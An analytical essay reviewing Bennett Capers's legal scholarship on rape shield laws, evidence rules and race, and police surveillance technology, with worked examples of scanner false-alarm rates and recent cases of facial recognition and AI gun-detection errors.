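In *Real Women, Real Rape* (2013), Capers argued that rape shield laws carry an implicit message that jurors should assume the complainant is a virgin, or at least a "good girl", and therefore deserves protection. Feminists and prosecutors who wanted to end the old chastity test may have brought it back in another form. He also thinks the message fails when a complainant does not match jurors' assumptions about what a rape victim looks like. His criticism differs from that of many defense lawyers, who object that the laws keep out evidence defendants need, and that of some supporters, who complain that the laws have too many exceptions.

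Courtroom practice gives this criticism some support. As Capers notes in the 2018 article, prosecutors tell complainants to dress modestly for trial, which gives jurors evidence of good character without testimony. But the shield law does not require prosecutors to do this. Jurors who hear nothing about a woman's past might assume she is chaste, or might not think about it. The criticism depends on how often they make that assumption. Even if they often do, letting lawyers question her about her past could be worse.

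Capers's CV lists *People v. Regan* as citing the 2013 article. The citation is in Singas's dissent, which quotes him on the old "utmost resistance" rule, under which a woman had to fight as hard as she could for the attack to count legally as rape. Capers had written that the rule put the victim's response on trial. The citation does not concern his criticism of shield laws, and Singas goes on to describe New York's shield law as progress.

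In the case, a woman reported a rape within hours in August 2009, but prosecutors took four years to indict the man she named, largely because they did not seek a warrant for his DNA until 2012. He was convicted, but Judge Rowan Wilson, writing for the majority, threw out the indictment because prosecutors could not justify 31 months of the delay. Singas thought the ruling punished the victim for the state's negligence.

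### Borrowing from hearsay

In *Rape, Truth, and Hearsay* (2017), Capers used an Indiana case, *Stephens v. Miller*, to propose a new test for sexual history evidence. In 1987 a woman said that an acquaintance, Lonnie Stephens, had tried to rape her in her trailer. Stephens said they had been having consensual sex until he said that another man, Tim Hall, had told him what she liked, and suggested swapping partners. He claimed that she angrily told him to leave and later invented the charge.

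The trial judge applied the shield law and let Stephens say only that he had said "something" that angered her. The jury convicted him, and he received twenty years. In 1994 a federal appeals court let the conviction stand, with five judges dissenting. Capers suspects that the vague word made Stephens sound like a liar, because people tend to associate detail with honesty.

His solution comes from the rule against hearsay, which restricts out-of-court statements only when a lawyer offers them to prove that they are true. If a mechanic tells a driver that her brakes are failing, the remark is hearsay when a lawyer uses it to prove that the brakes were bad, but not when the lawyer uses it to prove that she was warned. Capers would have judges also ask what evidence of sexual history is being used to prove. Under that approach, the jury could have heard the remark about Hall, because Stephens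 needed to prove only that the woman heard it and became angry, not that she had ever slept with Hall.

The test handles the evidence in *Stephens* logically, but it is less effective at protecting complainants. The woman would still have to sit in court while a man repeated gossip about her sex life, which is what the shield law's sponsors wanted to prevent. She could not defeat the evidence by proving the gossip false, since its truth would no longer matter. A defendant could also invent such a remark, and Stephens had already lied to the police about where he had been and asked a friend to back him up.

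Capers also wants to use the test when a defendant says he honestly and reasonably believed the woman had consented. This use is riskier because the defendant could say he had heard that she slept with many people, and offer the rumor only to explain his belief. Jurors would then be close to the old reasoning that a woman who said yes to others probably said yes to him. A judge could still exclude the rumor as unfairly prejudicial, but judges would need to do so often for the shield to have much effect.

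Capers's 2017 and 2018 articles are in some tension. In the first, he wants to give jurors more evidence and trust them to use it only for its proper purpose, but in the second he doubts that they can see a defendant's skin color or suit without misusing that information.

### Expert witnesses and *Critical Evidence*

Ordinary witnesses mostly describe what they saw or heard, while experts may give opinions. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court required an expert's method to be generally accepted in its field. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to assess reliability themselves, for example by asking whether anyone has tested the method and how often it goes wrong. The federal standard is now in Federal Rule of Evidence 702.

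Capers (2023), in *Race, Gatekeeping, Magical Words, and the Rules of Evidence*, argues that the rules of evidence seem to favor some people over others by race, so that courts treat people's knowledge unequally. For example, courts often let police officers testify as experts on drug slang because of their experience, but lawyers rarely call residents of the same neighborhood, who may understand it better. Capers would rewrite the rules to make them fairer and even anti-racist. He hoped the short essay would be a "conversation starter" for longer work. Gonzales Rose, Bhasin and Piston, who thank him for comments on their draft, have since drawn on defense lawyers' views and case law to look for ways antiracist expert evidence could help defendants.

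*Critical Evidence*, a 400-page collection that Capers edited with Harris and Simon-Kerr, addresses the same concern. The three editors wrote the introduction together. Cambridge University Press scheduled the book for October 31, 2026, but its publication on that date is unconfirmed. In its description of the book, the publisher presents evidence law as a question of power and says that many rules favor insiders over poor people, women, people of color, disabled people and LGBTQ+ people.

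### Rewriting *Katz*

In 2022 Capers also co-edited two books of rewritten court opinions, *Critical Race Judgments* and *Feminist Judgments: Criminal Law*. He edited the second with Sarah Deer and Corey Rayburn Yung, who was the most sympathetic critic of his plan for private prosecution. Contributors to the feminist series may use only the facts and law available at the time of the original decision, to show that the judges could have reasoned differently even then.

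For *Critical Race Judgments*, Capers rewrote *Katz v. United States* (1967). FBI agents had put a listening device on the outside of a public phone booth in Los Angeles and recorded Charles Katz placing illegal bets. The government argued this was not a search because the agents never entered the booth. The Supreme Court disagreed, saying that the Fourth Amendment protects people rather than places. Justice John Harlan added the test courts still use, which is whether the person expected privacy and whether society accepts that expectation as reasonable.

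A critical race theorist would ask whose expectations count as society's. People in a heavily policed neighborhood may expect little privacy because the police have given them little, so under Harlan's test past intrusions can justify more. The equality principle Capers proposed in 2011 offers another approach because it does not depend on privacy alone. Katz won his case, so rewriting the opinion is of interest mainly for the reasoning that later courts would apply to other people.

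People who rewrite judicial opinions have an advantage over real judges, who need a majority and cannot know how later courts will use their words. For example, six months after *Katz*, the Supreme Court quoted it in *Terry v. Ohio*, which allowed stop and frisk.

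## Police technology, from cameras to AI

Since 2013, Capers has argued that the police should have more surveillance technology, provided they use it on everyone. Many scholars who share his concerns about race want the police to have less of it.

### Cameras that also record the police

Under Supreme Court precedent, the Fourth Amendment does not protect what people knowingly expose in public, so police can generally film a street without a warrant or any particular suspicion. In "Crime, Surveillance, and Communities" (2013), Capers challenged that rule but did not want to take down the cameras. According to Camille Nelson's 2014 review for Jotwell, he reasoned that people who talk to an acquaintance take the risk that he is an informer, but not the risk that a hidden device is recording them when nobody is there to hear. Capers applied this distinction to watching as well as listening.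 Under his approach, filming a street would count as a search and would have to be reasonable.

He thought most public cameras would pass that test, because they do not restrict anyone's movement and they help police deter and solve crimes. Because cameras also record officers, they may discourage unjustified stops and beatings, a benefit he counted but courts usually leave out. If people then saw the police as more legitimate, they would be more willing to obey the law, as he had argued in his 2008 article on perjury.

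Christopher Slobogin (2013), in *Community Control Over Camera Surveillance*, doubted that courts would treat filming as a search, because even a quiet street usually has a few people who can see what the camera sees. The Supreme Court had also let police photograph private property from aircraft, reasoning that anyone could have flown over it. Slobogin wanted the people under surveillance to help decide whether to allow it.

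The evidence on whether cameras improve police behavior is mixed. Nelson cited the small police force in Rialto, California, where uses of force fell from 60 in 2011 to 25 the next year after officers began wearing cameras. But a randomized trial of more than 2,000 officers in Washington, D.C., published in 2017, found no clear effect on force or complaints. Public cameras might do better because officers cannot switch them off. In *Race, Technology, and the Future of Policing* (2016), Capers noted that an officer involved in the death of Keith Scott in Charlotte apparently did not activate his body camera until after the shooting.

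### Replacing an officer's suspicion

Capers developed a broader argument in *Race, Policing, and Technology* (2017) and *Policing, Technology, and Doctrinal Assists* (2018). He begins by arguing that human suspicion is unreliable because most people, including police officers, unconsciously associate race with crime. The law of stop and frisk does little to correct this, because officers only have to explain a stop afterward and judges rarely hear about stops that turned up nothing. Stops in New York turned up guns so rarely that Capers, citing Jeffrey Fagan, compares their success rate to that of random searches. In New Jersey, troopers found evidence of crime in 13% of searches of Black drivers and 25% of searches of white drivers.

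Capers would replace much of this guesswork with information. Cameras would cover virtually all public spaces, and facial recognition software would compare recorded faces with arrest photos, driver's licenses and social media. Police would also have access to commercial data and to "automated suspicion algorithms", programs that learn which patterns in data tend to go with crime. Terahertz scanners would look for guns. As TalksOnLaw's *Police Technology* explains, the body gives off radiation that passes through clothing but not through metal.

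Capers imagines a scanner showing officers that a Black teenager with a bulge in his jacket has only a phone and that a white tourist has a gun. Data would show them that a Hispanic driver who keeps circling the block works nearby and is probably looking for parking.

Police can use the scanner to clear the teenager without learning who he is, but to clear the driver they must know where he works, which means having similar information about anyone who might drive past. A visitor or someone who works for cash might look more suspicious simply because police have fewer records about him.

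### Privacy and the courts

Capers accepts that his plan would reduce people's privacy, but he wants to spread the loss more evenly. He distinguishes the "hard surveillance" of people of color from "soft surveillance" of everyone. White Americans would give up some privacy to cameras and databases, and police would stop fewer Black and Hispanic people. He asks readers to judge the exchange from behind the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", as if they did not know their own race. *Policing in a Democracy Without Privacy* similarly argues that the loss of privacy will at least lead to more equal treatment.

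Capers offers three replies to people who fear the end of privacy. The first is that Americans have already given up much of their privacy to companies such as Amazon and Netflix, although those companies, unlike the police, cannot arrest people. The second is that privacy as people know it is fairly recent, since most Americans in 1791 lived in small communities where neighbors knew each other's business. In those communities, however, people watched each other. His third and best reply is that the alternative is worse, because police now stop millions of innocent people. This argument holds only if surveillance replaces those stops, and police could easily use it to make more of them.

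The final step, which concerns the courts, is what Capers calls a "doctrinal assist", the help that technology can give to weak legal rules. In 1921, for example, federal agents searched a car on the highway between Detroit and Grand Rapids and found 68 bottles of illegal whiskey and gin. The Supreme Court excused them from getting a warrant because the car could have driven away before they returned with one. A judge can now approve a warrant by video call in minutes, so Capers wants courts to stop accepting that reason. The Supreme Court moved in this direction in *Missouri v. McNeely* (2013), when it refused to let police routinely skip the warrant for blood tests of drunk-driving suspects.

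Courts could also reward police for using technology that protects people's rights. If an officer records a request to search, judges could treat the recording as nearly decisive evidence of whether the person consented. Capers says that courts encouraged written consent forms in much the same way, and that all but four states used them by 2013. These are his most practical proposals because they require little more than a phone and record what the officer did without collecting data on the rest of the public.

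### A scanner on a busy street

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 pedestrians walk past a scanner and 10 of them have guns. The scanner detects 95% of guns and wrongly flags 2% of unarmed people. On average, it will give 9.5 correct alarms and 19.8 false ones, so about 32% of its alarms will be correct.

In *Floyd*, by comparison, officers found a weapon in 1.5% of frisks. At that rate, they would have to frisk about 630 people to find 9.5 weapons, whereas officers who responded to every scanner alarm would find as many by stopping about 29. But the share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how many people are armed. If only one pedestrian in 1,000 has a gun, fewer than 5% of the alarms will be correct.

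| Per 1,000 pedestrians | Scanner, 10 armed | Scanner, 1 armed | No scanner, 10 armed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed people flagged | 9.5 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Unarmed people flagged | 19.8 | 20.0 | 0 |
| Correct alarms | 32% | 4.5% | No alarms |

Suppose the first and last columns describe two neighborhoods where people carry guns at the same rate. All the mistaken stops happen in the neighborhood with the scanner. Police will also record guns only there, which may seem to justify the choice of location. An unarmed resident who walks past the scanner twice a day for 50 days has about an 87% chance of at least one false alarm, if each scan is independent. So a scanner that is equally accurate for everyone can still produce a large racial disparity.

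Capers anticipates this objection and hopes that communities will use "race audits", an idea of Robin Lenhardt's, to check where police put scanners. The concern is realistic, since *Race and Surveillance Brief* (Radiya-Dixit and Djanegara, 2023) reports that New York's non-white neighborhoods have a disproportionate number of security cameras. Capers had noted that American cities tended to put cameras in poor, Black and brown areas or around likely terrorist targets, and he took this as a reason to extend them to nearly all public places. But a city that cannot afford scanners everywhere has to choose where to put them, and an audit that exposes a bad choice can correct it only if someone has the power to move the scanners.

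In 2024, New York tested a different kind of weapons scanner, a walk-through model, at 20 subway stations. The police reported 118 false alarms in 2,749 scans. The scanners detected 12 knives and no guns, so about 9% of the alarms were correct.

Even when a gun scanner's alarm is correct, the person may be carrying the gun legally. Capers compares the scanner to a drug-sniffing dog, whose sniff the Supreme Court does not treat as a search because it reveals only contraband. He applies this comparison mainly to places where few people have gun licenses. In 2022, however, the Court recognized a right to carry a handgun in public for self-defense, so police now have less reason to assume that a hidden gun is illegal.

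### Afrofuturism and policing in 2044

The critic Mark Dery coined the word "Afrofuturism" in 1994 for speculative fiction about African American concerns and technology, but the genre has much older examples. In *Blake*, Martin Delany's alternative history from the 1850s, enslaved people in Cuba and the United States organize a successful revolution. The 2018 film *Black Panther*, set in a technologically advanced African country, made the genre far better known.

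In *Afrofuturism, Critical Race Theory, and Policing in the Year 2044*, Capers (2019) uses this tradition to imagine American policing after white people become a minority, which the Census Bureau had projected for 2044. He is also interested in the years after, when people of color might have political and economic power to match their numbers. He calls the article storytelling, in the manner of Derrick Bell, who wrote about space traders to examine race and law.

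Some of the technologies, including citywide cameras, facial recognition and gun scanners, appear in his earlier work. He adds software that recognizes people by their voice or walk, DNA records from newborns, and devices that disable guns or stop cars from a distance. Police might also implant microchips in people they arrest and others considered "at risk". Capers had discussed microchips and scanners in "Techno-Policing", a short 2018 essay.

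Capers expects less crime, because people could almost never commit one in public undetected. Police would also solve more crimes in Black and brown communities, which would reduce under-enforcement. Almost half of American homicide victims are Black, although Black people make up about 13% of the population. Racial profiling would decline because cameras and scanners do not have unconscious biases, and police would use less force if they knew a suspect was unarmed. Cameras could also protect people from false accusations. In 2018 a white woman in New York called the police and accused a nine-year-old Black boy of groping her, and a store's video showed that his backpack had brushed against her.

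Capers qualifies the claim that machines are unbiased with the words "absent human intervention". He notes that algorithms produce flawed results when their data is flawed, and that programmers may build in their own prejudices. He predicts that Black and brown people, who have experienced such biases, will insist on regular audits. But human intervention is hard to avoid, because people decide where to put cameras, which photos to store and what to do when an alarm sounds.

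The microchips also fit poorly with his case for equal surveillance. Cameras watch everyone, but police would implant chips only in selected people, including some whom no court had convicted. Capers thinks chips could make pretrial jail unnecessary and could one day let police disable a person without other force. If arrests are racially biased, as he argues they now are, the selection of people for implants will be too.

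The police departments of 2044 would be smaller and more diverse. Recruits would use virtual reality to experience a police encounter as someone of a different race or sex. A Supreme Court under Chief Justice Sonia Sotomayor would allow untargeted public cameras because they make policing more equal, and it would require officers to tell people they can refuse a search. Most recreational drugs and minor "quality of life" offenses would be legal, while racial discrimination and some hate speech would be crimes. Legislators or the Court would end the death penalty, and prison would be a last resort. Judges would have algorithms to tailor sentences, and the few remaining trials might come close to "trial by machine".

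Capers does not include robot police officers in this future. He mentions *RoboCop* only as a film that imagines a mostly white future. The robots he predicts are sex robots, which he thinks could help reduce sexual assault.

Much of the fall in crime would come from redistributed wealth, better access to housing and jobs, and gun control, so it is hard to tell from the story how much the technology would achieve without them. A change in who holds power would not guarantee better policing either. Capers acknowledges James Forman's finding that Washington, D.C., and other majority-Black cities reproduced unequal policing, largely because they did not get wider help from state and federal governments. He leaves how to reach the future he imagines to another article.

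He continued to promote Afrofuturism as a way of thinking about law. He guest-edited a special issue of the journal *Critical Analysis of Law*, whose contributors met at an online conference in May 2022 (C4eJournal, *Afrofuturism and the Law*, 2022). In "Afrofuturism and the Law: A Manifesto," published in a *Georgetown Law Journal* symposium, Capers (2024) asked what the movement should be and whether it needed defined limits. He also stressed the Afrofuturist idea that past, present and future coexist and keep changing.

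### "Now?"

In *Now?*, an essay for the journal *Dædalus*, Capers (2025) answers the question of what from the present will haunt people in the future. He first considers slavery, then settles on police technology. He is afraid of how the state will use its tools, but says he is not worried, at least for now, that AI will replace people or that machines will attack them as in *The Terminator*.

Capers describes surveillance as nearly perfect and points out what that could mean in states that have made abortion a crime. He also criticizes predictive policing and the algorithms that help judges decide on bail and sentences. He thinks that if courts get used to these algorithms, they might next use AI to help decide guilt.

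Capers thinks *Diaz v. United States* (2024) could lead to AI verdicts. Diaz said she did not know there were drugs in her car, and the Supreme Court let a federal agent testify that most drug couriers know what they are carrying. Capers asks whether courts might apply the "general knowledge" of an AI model in the same way. The ruling falls well short of allowing an AI verdict, because the jury still had to decide what Diaz knew.

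Capers calls AI "the laundering of biases". A program trained on biased records gives biased results, and officials blame the machine. For example, if police have searched one neighborhood more than others, they will have found more drugs there. A program trained on records of those searches may send them back, and they can then describe the decision as neutral. In his earlier articles, Capers treated biased algorithms mainly as a technical fault that audits could correct, but he now adds that officials may find the fault convenient.

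He has also become more wary of machines in court. In 2019 he suggested that something close to trial by machine would remove bias, and he included algorithmic sentencing in the better future he imagined. Six years later he presented both as dangers. But he still wants to use technology to reduce crime and racial profiling, and he thinks the real problem is society rather than the machines.

In 2025 he also gives more attention to who chooses the technology. He takes this idea from Ngozi Okidegbe, a law professor who wants to democratize the algorithms that courts use to predict how defendants will behave before trial. Capers would give heavily policed communities a say in what police use, and he thinks it would be even better for those communities to build their own tools.

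Letting communities choose could defeat his earlier plan, because soft surveillance is fair, in his view, only if it covers everyone. Wealthy white neighborhoods might refuse it because they would have the most privacy to lose. Some Black communities might refuse too, since the Black Lives Matter platform he cited in *Policing, Technology, and Doctrinal Assists* called for an end to mass surveillance of Black people. If only some neighborhoods accepted cameras, surveillance would be as uneven as before.

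### False matches and false alarms

Other critics doubt that police can use these tools fairly at all. Scannell argues in *This is Not Minority Report* that algorithms cannot "code out" race because race has been part of American policing from the start. Chaz Arnett, a law professor at the University of Maryland, argues in *Black Lives Monitored* for less reliance on the police, whereas Capers openly wants more policing. In *Race Surveillance Resistance*, Arnett adds that police are gaining surveillance power just as the means of controlling their misconduct weaken.

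One of Arnett's examples is Baltimore, where police secretly used aircraft to film much of the city in 2016. They ran a public version of the program in 2020, and a federal appeals court held in 2021 that it violated the Fourth Amendment. The secrecy of the 2016 program is a problem for Capers's reliance on audits, because residents cannot audit a program they do not know about.

Facial recognition has improved since 2019, when federal tests found that many programs were 10 to 100 times as likely to produce false matches for Black and Asian faces as for white ones. But police can still misuse a match. In January 2025 the *Washington Post* reported at least eight known wrongful arrests that followed a facial recognition match. That April, New York police arrested Trevis Williams, a Black man, after software returned him as a possible match for a suspect in a video and the victim picked him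 out of a photo lineup. He was about eight inches taller than the man she had described. Because the software finds people who resemble the suspect, it can make a witness more likely to identify the wrong person.

Data from Williams's phone put him miles from the crime, and prosecutors later dropped the case. This gives some support to Capers's view that data can clear innocent people, but police arrested Williams even though the data was available to them.

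In October 2025 an AI system that looks for guns in security camera footage mistook a student's bag of Doritos for a gun at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County and raised an alarm. School safety staff reviewed the alert and canceled it, but the principal did not know this and contacted the school's police officer, who called for help. Officers arrived with guns drawn and handcuffed the student, a Black 16-year-old.

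Capers expects police to use less force when a scanner indicates that someone is unarmed. But at Kenwood, a false alarm led officers to arrive expecting a gun. In the street scanner example, about two-thirds of the alarms would send officers to an unarmed person they expected to be armed.
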